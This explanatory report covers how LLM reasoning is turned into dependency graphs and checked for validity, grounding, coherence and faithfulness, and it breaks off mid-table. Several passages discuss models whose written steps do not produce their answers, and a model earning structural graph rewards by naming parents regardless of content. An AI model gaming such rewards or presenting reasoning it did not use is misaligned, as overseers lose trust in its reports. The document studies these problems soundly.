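# Reasoning graphs checked by several AI agents: what the checks verify, and whether the written steps produced the answer

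## From written reasoning to reasoning graphs

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps to answer, the model usually writes out some working in ordinary text before its answer. This working is called its chain-of-thought. A reasoning graph holds the same kind of working in a stricter form, in which each step is a separate entry and arrows show which earlier steps it rests on. Researchers have built a range of systems that produce such graphs and pass them to a verifier, which accepts or rejects each step or the whole graph. The verifier may be a second language model, an ordinary program or a logic solver. In some of these systems, several agents (language models with assigned roles, and often with tools) share the checking.

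People can easily overestimate what a check of a reasoning graph establishes. A graph can pass one test and fail another, and a model can write down good reasoning without using it to reach its answer.

### How a model writes a chain-of-thought

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the process mathematically in *Tree of Thoughts*. Let x be the problem and z₁, …, zₙ the steps. The model draws each step zᵢ from a probability distribution p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), which depends on the problem and the earlier steps, and then draws the answer y from p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ). In practice, the model writes the steps and answer as one continuous text, and no rule defines whether a step is a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph.

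Writing down intermediate steps can help a model compute an answer. Each pass through the network produces one token and performs a limited amount of computation, so a long calculation may not fit into one pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps let the model record partial results and use them in later computation, for as many steps as the problem needs.

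The same arrangement lets an early error spread, because every later step takes the faulty text as input. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With a chain of thought, the model solved 4% of the games, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step, or roughly three words. In *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Lian and Li (2025) estimate a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. By that estimate, a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time is sound about 60% of the time.

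Models newer than GPT-4 that were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often revisit earlier conclusions. This gives them a chance to correct those conclusions, but it also makes the text harder to follow. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes long traces that backtrack, branch into subproblems and later combine the partial results.

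Written reasoning can leave out which earlier steps each step depends on. Suppose a model is asked how many pens Ana has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 6 pens. It might write: "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Ana gives away 6. That leaves 30." The third sentence depends on the first two, while the second depends only on the problem, but the text doesn't mark these dependencies. A reader can easily infer the links among three sentences, but with three hundred, a checker has to work out what each sentence depends on before it can judge whether the sentence follows. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, call steps and dependencies in free text "entangled". *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) makes the related point that a single chain can collapse dependencies that form a graph.

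### Nodes, edges and order

In a reasoning graph, each step is a node. An arrow, called an edge, runs to each node from every earlier node it uses, and those earlier nodes are called its parents. The pens problem needs five nodes.

| Node | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 pens in a box | none (from the problem) |
| B | 3 boxes | none (from the problem) |
| C | 12 × 3 = 36 | A, B |
| D | 6 pens given away | none (from the problem) |
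| E | 36 − 6 = 30 | C, D |

A, B and D have no parents, so they are sources and hold the information given in the problem. E has no outgoing arrow, so it is the sink and holds the answer. C is an intermediate node.

Most systems require the graph to be a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every edge has a direction, and "acyclic" means that no series of links starting from a node leads back to that node (*DyVal*, 2023). In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) treat formal mathematical proofs as DAGs and point out that the acyclic condition prohibits circular reasoning, in which an expression is derived from itself.

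A topological order is any listing of the nodes in which each one comes after all of its parents. A graph usually has several. The pens graph has eight, because E must come last and C must follow A and B, but D can come anywhere before E. All eight are acceptable ways to write out the same argument. A verifier that follows such an order checks every premise before the step that uses it. The arrows also show which other steps an error affects. If C is wrong, E is in doubt, but A, B and D are not.

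### Trees and graphs as search methods

Trees and graphs of LLM output became well known in 2023 for another purpose, searching for solutions. In Yao and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts, each node is a partial solution. The model proposes several ways to continue and then rates the results. In the Game of 24, the ratings are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", and the search keeps the five best candidates at each step. The method raised GPT-4's success rate on the puzzle from 4% to 74%. The ratings are rough guesses about which branches are worth pursuing, and Yao and colleagues say they need only be "approximately helpful".

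*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added the option of merging branches. To sort a long list, for example, the system splits it, then has the model sort the pieces and merge them. An arrow from one thought to another means that the system included the first directly in the prompt that asked for the second. It does not show that the second thought follows from the first. The design also allows a loop from a thought to itself, for repeated refinement.

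Graph of Thoughts includes a module for scoring and validation. In the sorting task, a simple function counts neighbouring numbers in the wrong order and digits that were lost or duplicated. These scores measure how well a candidate output meets the task and help decide which candidates to keep. Both methods therefore structure the search for an answer. Verifying step by step that the answer follows from stated premises is a separate task, which requires a graph whose arrows represent logical dependence.

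### Three ways to obtain a reasoning graph

The easiest way to get a reasoning graph is to tell the model to write one. Zhang and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt and have the model write every step in three parts: an "Edge", the justification; the "Parents", the numbers of the steps it uses; and the "Node", the conclusion. In one of their problems, step 4 cites step 1, an equation containing log(x − 1), and concludes that x must be greater than 1. This method requires no training, but the parents are the model's own report of what it used. Zhang and colleagues also had separate reasoning models work out the dependencies, and the resulting graphs were statistically equivalent in structure. This suggests that different readers find the same logic in a solution, but it isn't evidence that the model followed that logic when it produced the answer.

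A second way is to extract the graph from finished text. Banfi and colleagues first cut a chain-of-thought into steps at words such as "Therefore" and "However". A small language model then labels the relation between each step and every earlier step, for instance as inference, background knowledge, repetition or none. The number of pairs grows quickly, and 40 steps make 780 pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that goes through the steps in sequence and picks each step's parents from the steps before it, so the order of the text is a topological order of the graph.

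That guarantee can fail when the extractor merges steps that repeat the same content, as Banfi and colleagues do. Suppose step 2 supports step 3, step 3 supports step 5, and step 5 restates step 2. Merging steps 2 and 5 leaves one arrow from step 2 to step 3 and another back, so the graph has a cycle and is no longer a DAG. Banfi and colleagues keep such cycles on purpose, as signs that the model returned to an earlier point.

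Another risk is that the extracting model improves the reasoning it reads. If it fills a gap or corrects a sum, a verifier will pass a graph that is better than the original reasoning. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) guards against this with a prompt that tells the extractor to keep any stated fact that a later calculation needs, and not to solve the problem again or substitute a cleaner derivation. Yang and colleagues instead have a model merge several solutions into a single DAG. This helps them choose among answers, but the merged graph no longer records any one line of reasoning.

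The third way is to train a model to produce graphs. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For arithmetic, their graphs contain constant nodes, which hold a number, and operation nodes, which hold an operator and a list of inputs. Training starts with example graphs and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards a well-formed graph, a correct result and intermediate values that match a reference solution. An executor, a program with no language model, then runs the graph in topological order and returns the value of the last node. The pens problem fits this format exactly, but harder mathematics fits it less well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the graph-trained models averaged 19% correct, against 61% for the same models after ordinary reinforcement learning on free text. Senatorov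 and colleagues caution that models can solve much of MATH by recall, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser format that also covers programming tasks. Each node has an identifier, a list of parent identifiers and free text, and a label such as "known", "aggregate" or "reflect" marks the kind of step. The training graphs come from a larger pipeline in which a teacher model solves a problem in ordinary text and a language model translates the solution into a graph, so a model trained on these graphs can inherit mistakes made in the translation.

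### Four properties that a graph can have or lack

Suppose a model writes 12 × 3 = 34 in node C, then 34 − 6 = 28, and answers 28. The subtraction is correct, but the multiplication lacks step validity because its result does not follow from the premises it cites. To catch the error, a verifier has to rework the step from its parents, which a calculator can do for arithmetic.

The shape of the graph does not reveal this error, because the arrows are the same whether node C contains 34 or 36. Banfi and colleagues trained a classifier on graph structure without the text of the steps. It identified redundant steps with 66.5% accuracy, but recognised only 7.9% of the steps that an LLM judge had marked as hallucinated. The error in node C cannot occur in the arithmetic format of Senatorov and colleagues, because an operation node has no field for a result and the executor computes the value. A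 model can still choose the wrong operation or inputs.

Now suppose the model misreads the problem and uses 4 boxes throughout. It writes 12 × 4 = 48 and 48 − 6 = 42, and both steps follow. But the reasoning fails on grounding, which requires the starting premises to match the problem, the data or the source, because the problem mentions 3 boxes. A verifier that sees only the graph cannot detect the error, and an executor would return 42. Comparing each source node with the text of the problem, or in other settings with the document or data it came from, would catch the error.

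If node B in that example held 4 boxes but node C multiplied 12 by 3, the graph would contradict itself. It would then lack coherence, which requires that steps support one another and do not contradict one another. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the case of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step has explained where the 42 came from. A verifier looks for such faults by comparing steps with each other, for example with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The graph with 4 boxes throughout would pass this check. The graph with 34 might also pass, since every number it uses appears in an earlier node.

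Papers do not all distinguish these properties in the same way. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many researchers treat coherence as a kind of validity, and Nwadike and colleagues similarly require a valid trace to be both locally correct and globally consistent. A reported "validity" score may therefore cover one property or two.

In the last case, all five nodes are correct and the answer is 30, but the model had seen the pens problem during training and recalled the answer without using the graph. The graph would rightly pass every check described so far, because the argument is sound. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, so this trace is unfaithful. Other researchers use "faithful" for text that agrees with its source or with the preceding steps, which is closer to grounding and validity.

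Senatorov and colleagues tested for this kind of recall in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems much like this one. Their test for memorized examples flagged 28.2% of the problems for Qwen3-4B, against 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. In response, they changed what the arithmetic signs mean in each problem and stated the new rules in the prompt. If "×" meant "the first number plus twice the second", 12 × 3 would be 18, and with ordinary subtraction Ana would have 12 pens left, so a model that recalled 30 would be wrong.

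Written steps can also be faithful but invalid. The model that wrote 34 and answered 28 may have been entirely faithful, since 28 follows from its mistake. If it had written 34 and answered 30, the correct answer would suggest that the steps had not produced it. Invalid traces with correct answers are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. When the graph and the answer are both correct, reading them more closely reveals nothing about faithfulness. Testing it requires editing a step to see whether the answer changes as it should, or comparing the written steps with the computation inside the model.

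## Scoring a reasoning graph for coherence

A verifier can score coherence from the reasoning trace alone, without a source document, reference answer or solver, because it only has to compare the steps with one another. This makes coherence a tempting way to choose between several answers to the same question when nobody knows which is right. *Theorem-of-Thought* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among three agents this way.

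### How Theorem-of-Thought selects an answer

The three agents are copies of one language model, each instructed to use a different style of reasoning. Abduction looks for the best explanation of some observations, such as inferring overnight rain from a wet lawn. In the paper's notation, it picks the hypothesis H that maximises P(H | O, K), where O is the observations and K is background knowledge. Deduction derives a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. Induction generalises from examples to a rule, such as concluding that rain wets lawns after seeing the lawn wet after every rainfall.

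The prompt includes the name of the reasoning style and instructions to give numbered steps, any principles or assumptions involved, and a final answer. No later part of the system checks whether an agent reasoned in its assigned style. The agents work separately and never see each other's steps.

The system turns each agent's trace into a graph with one node per step. RoBERTa-MNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) model, then classifies pairs of steps, and the link between them gets a trust score θ of 0.95 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral or 0.10 for contradiction. These values are fixed, so an entailment scores 0.95 regardless of the classifier's confidence in that label.

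Every node starts with a belief of 0.5. The system moves through the graph in topological order and gives each step a new belief, computed from the belief p in its parent and the trust score θ on the link between them:

f(p, θ) = pθ / (pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ))

A step with several parents gets the average of the values this formula returns for each parent. The first step has no parent and stays at 0.5.

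A graph's score is the mean belief of its nodes minus their mean entropy. The entropy of a belief p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The system takes its answer from the last step of the highest-scoring graph and discards the other two.

The rule for several parents is never used, because the NLI model compares only adjacent steps. Abdaljalil and colleagues confirm this when they state that a trace of s steps needs at most s − 1 comparisons. Each step after the first therefore has exactly one parent, the step before it, and the graph is in effect a chain. A chain is poorly suited to arguments that combine premises. In the pens problem, 36 − 6 = 30 depends on both the total and the number given away, and neither premise entails it alone, so a classifier that checks one premise at a time could correctly label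 a sound step "neutral".

### What the belief formula rewards

The formula is easier to follow in odds, p/(1 − p). Each link multiplies the parent's odds by θ/(1 − θ), so an entailment multiplies them by 19, a neutral link multiplies them by 1.5 and a contradiction divides them by 9. The calculations below are original to this report and apply the published formulas, with natural logarithms for the entropy.

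A neutral label means that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it, but the label still raises belief in the second sentence. Five neutral links in a row multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises belief from 0.50 to 0.88. An agent could therefore write six unrelated remarks and finish with high confidence in the last one.

Contradictions, meanwhile, cost less than entailments earn. Two entailments followed by a contradiction multiply the odds by 19 × 19 / 9, or about 40, and leave a belief of 0.98. Since the answer comes from the last step, the system can be almost certain of an answer that contradicts the step just before it. The effect carries through to the score that decides between graphs:

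| Links in a four-step trace | Belief in last step | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment, entailment | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| entailment, entailment, contradiction | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| contradiction, entailment, entailment | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| neutral, neutral, neutral | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| contradiction, contradiction, contradiction | 0.00 | −0.12 |

A contradiction at the start of the trace lowers the coherence score far more than one at the end, because it also lowers belief in the steps that follow. A contradiction at the end, where the answer is, lowers the score by only 0.03.

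The score also depends on the number of steps. Belief rises along any chain of neutral links, so eight steps joined only by neutral links score 0.29, slightly more than two steps joined by an entailment (0.28). And because entropy is low for firm disbelief as well as firm belief, the four steps that contradict each other throughout score −0.12, slightly more than two steps joined by a neutral link (−0.13).

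These results come from misapplying Bayes' rule, which is the correct way to update belief in a single claim when independent evidence about it arrives. Each step in an argument is a new claim that depends on earlier ones, so every added step is another chance for error. Applying the rule along a chain instead treats the fifth step as the same claim as the first, with four pieces of independent evidence in its favour.

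Yang and colleagues respect this by multiplying success rates, so belief can only fall as a chain gets longer. When a step has several parents from the same line of reasoning, it needs all of them, so the system multiplies their rates. When the parents come from different lines of reasoning, only one has to succeed, so two parents at 0.8 each give 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. For ten links rated 0.95 each, the Theorem-of-Thought formula gives a belief of almost exactly 1, while multiplication gives 0.60.

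Abdaljalil and colleagues name a different limitation of the method, that one weak step early in a long trace can lower the rating of a valid argument. The graph score does have this problem, as in the trace that opens with a contradiction, but belief in later steps recovers quickly. A single entailment brings it from 0.10 back to 0.68. They suggest better-calibrated uncertainty and finer-grained entailment scores as remedies.

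### Accuracy on two benchmarks

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system with three small open models (Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on two benchmarks. MultiArith contains multi-step arithmetic word problems. In WebOfLies, people make claims about each other's honesty, and the task is to determine whether one of them tells the truth.

They compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought and with two methods that consider several continuations. Self-consistency samples 20 chains and takes the most common answer. CoT-Decoding explores different decoding paths without prompting the model to reason.

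On WebOfLies, Theorem-of-Thought beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 29 percentage points with Mistral-7B and by 14 with DeepSeek-7B. With Phi-3.5-mini it reached 96%, behind CoT-Decoding at 99%. The paper also gives Mistral-7B's accuracy by difficulty, in percent. In the MultiArith columns, d is the depth of the operations and l is the length of the sequence.

| Method | WebOfLies, 3 statements | 4 statements | 5 statements | MultiArith, d0/l3 | d0/l4 | d2/l3 |
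|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 41 | 32 | 19 | 57 | 26 | 14 |
| Self-consistency | 48 | 47 | 38 | 21 | 6 | 17 |
| CoT-Decoding | 54 | 48 | **46** | 55 | 41 | **24** |
| Theorem-of-Thought | **70** | **56** | 43 | **59** | **45** | 21 |

The paper claims the best result in five of the six settings, but its table shows four. CoT-Decoding has the best result in the other two, which are the hardest setting on each benchmark, where checking the reasoning ought to help most. WebOfLies questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and all four methods did worse than that on questions with five statements.

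The self-consistency results also look odd. On the easiest MultiArith problems, voting over 20 chains scored 21%, while a single chain scored 57%. Voting usually helps or makes little difference. For example, Yang and colleagues found that a vote over five chains raised GPT-4o mini from 78.3% to 81.8% on MATH. Abdaljalil and colleagues call their result surprising and suggest that voting misses the logical structure of a problem. The low score could also come from how their test extracted and counted the sampled answers, in which case the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

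A bigger gap is that no test isolates the effect of the coherence score. The system differs from an ordinary chain-of-thought in its three prompts, its longer instructions and its way of choosing between graphs. There is no reported run in which one of the three agents was picked at random or the answer was chosen by majority vote among them, so the gains could come entirely from the prompts. The system does need less computation than self-consistency, with three full responses and some quick classifications instead of 20 responses.

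### Coherence and correctness across models

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) measured coherence and correctness separately. They gave seven models 975 questions from four sets covering arithmetic, multiple-choice knowledge, yes-or-no commonsense and synthetic stress tests. They split each response into sentences and had a natural language inference (NLI) model compare each sentence with the next. A response's coherence score was the share of these pairs that the NLI model did not label as contradictions, so neutral pairs counted as coherent.

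Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, coherence did not correlate significantly with correctness (r = −0.083). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so a modest relationship in either direction is still possible. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence of the seven models (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence (0.759) and the second-highest accuracy (71.9%).

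This may be partly because a model that writes less has fewer chances to contradict itself. Şenol and colleagues give a one-sentence response a perfect score by convention, because it has no pair of sentences to compare, and they warn against treating a high score as a sign of sound reasoning. They also cite earlier work in which NLI-based scores correlated only moderately with human judgments, at 0.453 or less.

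This is evidence against judging a model by the coherence of its reasoning. It bears less directly on Theorem-of-Thought, which compares three traces that one model wrote for the same question. The most coherent trace might be correct more often than the other two, even if models with more coherent reasoning are no more accurate overall. To find out, researchers would need to score many traces for each question and check how often the top-scoring one is correct. The 28 data points are also not independent, as Şenol and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from the same models and question sets.

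### Labelled steps in the Graph Reasoning Paradigm

Liu and colleagues use a large language model to score coherence, and they select training data by those scores. Their Graph Reasoning Paradigm gives every step one of seven labels. "Known" marks a condition or goal stated in the problem, "generate" marks a new step, and "aggregate" marks a conclusion drawn from several steps. A "refine" step improves the wording of another step, a "reflect" step re-examines one, a "reverse" step works backwards from the goal, and an "associate" step draws on a similar problem.

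One of their examples asks for all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The "known" nodes hold the conditions. Two "generate" nodes rewrite the numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7, and an "aggregate" node combines them into 9b + 7 = k(b + 7) for a whole number k. After trying the possible values of k, the trace uses a "reflect" node to recheck one case, 448/56 = 8, and a final "aggregate" node to add the two valid bases, 21 and 49.

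A judge model, Qwen3-Max, gives each node two scores between 0 and 1. The label-fit score measures whether the content is the kind of step that the label describes. The parent-child coherence score measures whether the step follows from its parents and builds on them. The judge considers all of a node's parents, so unlike a classifier that reads adjacent pairs, it can recognise a conclusion that needs two premises. But its instructions treat any node without parents as coherent by default, so a misread condition passes. They also call for a high score when a step consistently repeats its parent, so a graph can score well even if its steps repeat each other.

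If a graph fails either check, the system sends it back to the translating model with a list of the faulty nodes, and repeats this until the graph passes or the attempts run out. The coherence score is used to catch bad translations before they enter the training set, which holds about 40,300 mathematical and 12,000 programming examples. It doesn't need to separate right answers from wrong ones, because only traces whose final answer matches the known solution reach this stage.

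Reinforcement learning follows this first round of training. It rewards the shape of the graph and no longer checks the content of the steps. A "known" node must have no parents, a "refine" node exactly one and an "aggregate" node more than one. The reward is also higher if the graph is in one piece, has a path from the starting conditions to the answer and uses few tokens on dead ends. The model writes the lists of parents itself, so it could earn these rewards by naming suitable parents, whatever the steps contain.

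Liu and colleagues anticipated that a model might produce tidy graphs at the expense of correct answers. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is the share of attempts that are correct, a is the shape reward of one attempt and m is the mean shape reward among attempts with the same outcome, then the training signal for the attempt is:

- correct answer: (1 − r) + max(0, a − m)
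- wrong answer: −r + min(0, a − m)

A well-formed graph can earn a bonus for a correct answer, but it can't make up for a wrong answer. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO is the standard reinforcement learning method that Liu and colleagues modified.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.08 | 38.12 | 10.00 |
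| Trained on free-text reasoning | 76.45 | 67.80 | 31.50 |
| Trained on graphs | 81.60 | 75.00 | 40.00 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.75 | 79.85 | 43.80 |
| Graph rewards with the rule above | 91.20 | 82.50 | 46.67 |
| Graph rewards without the rule | 84.15 | 76.20 | 32.50 |

The last row is the most informative about coherence scores because it shows that rewarding the shape of the graph directly made the model worse at hard problems. Without the rule that puts correctness first, the model scored 32.5% on AIME24, below the 40.0% it had reached before reinforcement learning and below the result of ordinary GRPO.

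The gains from the full method are harder to interpret. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the increase from 43.80% to 46.67% amounts to less than one more problem solved, although the other two sets show similar gains. Training on graphs beat training on free text, but no run used graphs that hadn't been checked for coherence, so the improvement may come entirely from the graph format. The clearest practical benefit was shorter responses. When Liu and colleagues removed the two rewards for compact graphs, the average AIME24 response grew from 7,040 to 22,500 tokens and accuracy fell to 43.25%.

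### Computing a verdict from arguments

A coherent graph can still present only one side of a question. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have the model argue for and against a claim, then use a formula to calculate which side is stronger. The graph is a tree with the claim at its root, and each arrow marks either support or attack.

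The language model first writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two. The model then gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The rest is a fixed calculation that doesn't use a language model. It starts at the outermost arguments and works towards the claim.

If an argument has several attackers with strengths v₁, …, vₙ, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − v₁)…(1 − vₙ), and the same rule combines supporters. Let v₀ be the argument's base score, s the combined support and t the combined attack. The argument's final strength is then:

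- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − t), if support is stronger
- v₀ − v₀(t − s), if attack is stronger

When the two are equal, the argument keeps its base score. The system accepts the claim as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

In one published example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, has a strength of 0.85. The attacking argument, which cites the lack of precise historical records, has a strength of 0.70. If the claim starts from a neutral 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The published result is 0.75, which implies that the claim started at about 0.7, so most of the final score was set before the formula weighed any arguments.

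The accuracy results follow the same pattern. Freedman and colleagues started the method from either a neutral score or the model's own confidence in the claim. With two arguments, starting from the model's confidence gave higher accuracy in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o on claims adapted from medical exams, the arguments alone reached 74%, and adding the model's confidence raised this to 83%. Asking the model for its confidence without any arguments gave 82%, while a direct question and a chain-of-thought each gave 85%. Across all 22 combinations, adding the two arguments to the model's confidence changed accuracy by at most four points.

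Freedman and colleagues therefore rest their case on a person's ability to see how the arguments produced the verdict and to dispute them, rather than on accuracy. They prove that raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and that raising the base score of an opposing argument never increases it. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument rated 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in that argument could cut its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. However, the user still could not see why the language model had rated the argument 0.9, because it gave no explanation with the score.

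Later work extends the method. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for argumentative reasoning.

### When no exact check exists

Contradiction is stronger evidence than agreement, because steps that all agree may still all be wrong. If two steps contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and a verifier can establish this without knowing anything else about the subject.

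The pens graph that uses 4 boxes throughout is one such case. Each of its links is as strong as the matching link in the correct graph, so even a perfect NLI model would score the two graphs equally. A better formula for combining the scores would not help, so distinguishing the graphs requires a test of grounding.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. The steps in a reasoning trace are not, because the model writes each one with all the earlier ones in view, so they tend to fit together even if the first is wrong. The three agents in Theorem-of-Thought are more independent, although they use the same underlying model and so share many of its mistakes, but the system never checks whether their answers agree.

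The case for coherence scores is strongest when no better check is available. Freedman and colleagues give the example of the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. A supporter might say that milk is a traditional remedy, and an opponent that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. The claim involves no calculation or proof to check, and it doesn't break down into smaller steps. Many medical, legal and business decisions are like this. A verifier can still detect an argument that undermines itself, with little enough computation to screen every response.

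A contradiction detector works better here as a filter than as a way of ranking answers. A filter sends contradictory traces back for revision, as Liu and colleagues do with graphs that fail their checks, but passing it doesn't mean a trace is correct. Filtering also avoids the worst faults of the belief formula, because neutral links don't count in a trace's favor and later entailments can't offset a contradiction.

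For contested claims, a tree of arguments also gives a human reviewer individual arguments to examine. Freedman and colleagues propose that experts in a field add their own arguments. Experts can then supply a decisive objection that the model left out. No coherence score can detect that omission, because the tree can still be free of contradictions without the objection.

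## Checking a reasoning graph step by step

Most mathematical problems break down into steps that a verifier can check one at a time. The verifier receives each step together with its premises, so it tests the step's validity rather than its coherence. A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole solution and ask whether it contains a mistake. The same model can be much better at one of these tasks than at the other. To check steps separately, the system first needs a list of the premises each step uses.

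### Finding the premises of each step

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, could check whole solutions at once. For each of six sets of problems, they collected 50 sound solutions and 50 flawed ones and asked the model whether each was correct. It accepted 97% of the sound solutions but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. Overall it was right 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues suspected that the model was distracted because most of a long solution is irrelevant to any one step.

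Their method, Natural Program, makes the model state its premises as it writes. The model first numbers the facts in the problem, then numbers each step and lists the statements that the step uses. In the pens problem, the multiplication might read "#5 (by #1 #2) 12 × 3 = 36". For each step, the verifier receives only the step and the statements it cites, and a solution counts as valid only if every step passes. With this method, GPT-3.5 accepted 85% of the sound solutions and caught 54% of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%.

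The shorter context accounts for part of this gain. When Ling and colleagues showed the verifier every earlier statement instead of only the cited ones, accuracy fell to 57%. It also fell, to 53%, when they kept the short context but removed the prompt's worked example of how to check a step. The method brought no improvement on Last Letters, a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. Each step in that task depends on all the steps before it, so the context can't be shortened.

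A model can also cite the wrong premises for a step. One solution correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but cited only the statement that April had 0.35 inches less than March. The verifier rejected the step because 0.81 was not in the cited premise. Ling and colleagues count the rejection as a success, since the argument is incomplete as written. But discarding such solutions slightly lowered the share of correct final answers.

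*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents PARC, a method that extracts each step's premises after the solution is finished, so the model solving the problem can write in any format. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Leaving out a premise does more harm than including an unnecessary step, because the verifier can't confirm a step when one of its premises is missing.

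Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, found 98% of the premises in solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 97% in solutions to the harder MATH problems. About 19% and 30% of the steps it named as premises, respectively, were unnecessary. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference answers for this test, and a manual check of 71 samples found four discrepancies in the premises. Models generally did better when asked for all of a step's premises at once. Asking about each earlier step separately led them to include indirect premises, which in the pens graph would mean drawing an arrow from "12 pens in a box" straight to the final subtraction.

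PARC uses each step's premises to distinguish two kinds of faulty step. In the pens graph with 12 × 3 = 34, the mistake is in node C, and node E is faulty only because it uses that wrong number. Mukherjee and colleagues call E's fault an accumulation error. PARC finds accumulation errors by following the arrows from steps that have already failed, without further judgment from the model.

On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, this raised the share of accumulation errors that Llama 3.1-70B recognised from 12% to 58%, and the share of mistakes in the step itself from 61% to 75%. However, the share of correct steps it recognised fell from 97% to 89%. In MATH solutions that had reached the right answer, its accuracy on individual steps fell from 96% to 78%. A verifier that sees less context rejects more steps, and some of the extra rejections are wrong.

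### How Graph of Verification works

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, describe a general procedure for checking a reasoning graph with a language model. The system sorts the nodes into topological order, and the model checks them in that order. A node c passes under this rule:

T(c) = (T(p) is true for every parent p of c) and (the verifier accepts c, given its premises)

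A node with no parents must meet only the second condition, and the verifier compares it with the problem statement or general knowledge. The procedure can therefore test grounding. It stops at the first node that fails and reports it as the location of the error. A solution is valid only if every node passes.

Suppose the order for the pens graph is A, B, C, D, E, and node C contains 34. A and B pass, C fails, and the check ends there. E could not have passed anyway, because its parent failed. But D, the number of pens given away, does not depend on C and goes unchecked. If D were also wrong, a check using a different topological order could reach D before C and report it as the first error. When a graph contains several independent mistakes, the one reported first depends partly on the chosen order.

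The user chooses how much text the verifier checks at a time, from a single calculation to a whole paragraph, and how much context to supply with each unit. Checking small units locates an error precisely, but not all text divides neatly into them. If one unit covers the entire solution, the method becomes an ordinary whole-solution check. Supplying only a unit's direct parents in the graph keeps distraction low but requires a reliable list of premises, which isn't needed if the verifier receives everything verified so far.

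Fang and colleagues recommend checking formal calculations one step at a time with minimal context, and ordinary prose one paragraph at a time with full context. They ran one experiment with each combination. Since the size of the unit checked and the amount of context changed together, the experiments can't show how much either one contributes.

### Adding up number triangles

The first experiment uses a task with an unambiguous graph. A number triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number is left. A program generated 500 triangles of each size and changed one digit of one sum in about half of them. In a published example, 22218 + 21091 becomes 43209 instead of 43309, and the error carries through to the final result.

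Two rates make up the score. One is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the other is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the first wrong step. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero. These are the F1 scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024:

| Model and method | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs | 8 inputs |
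|---|---|---|---|---|
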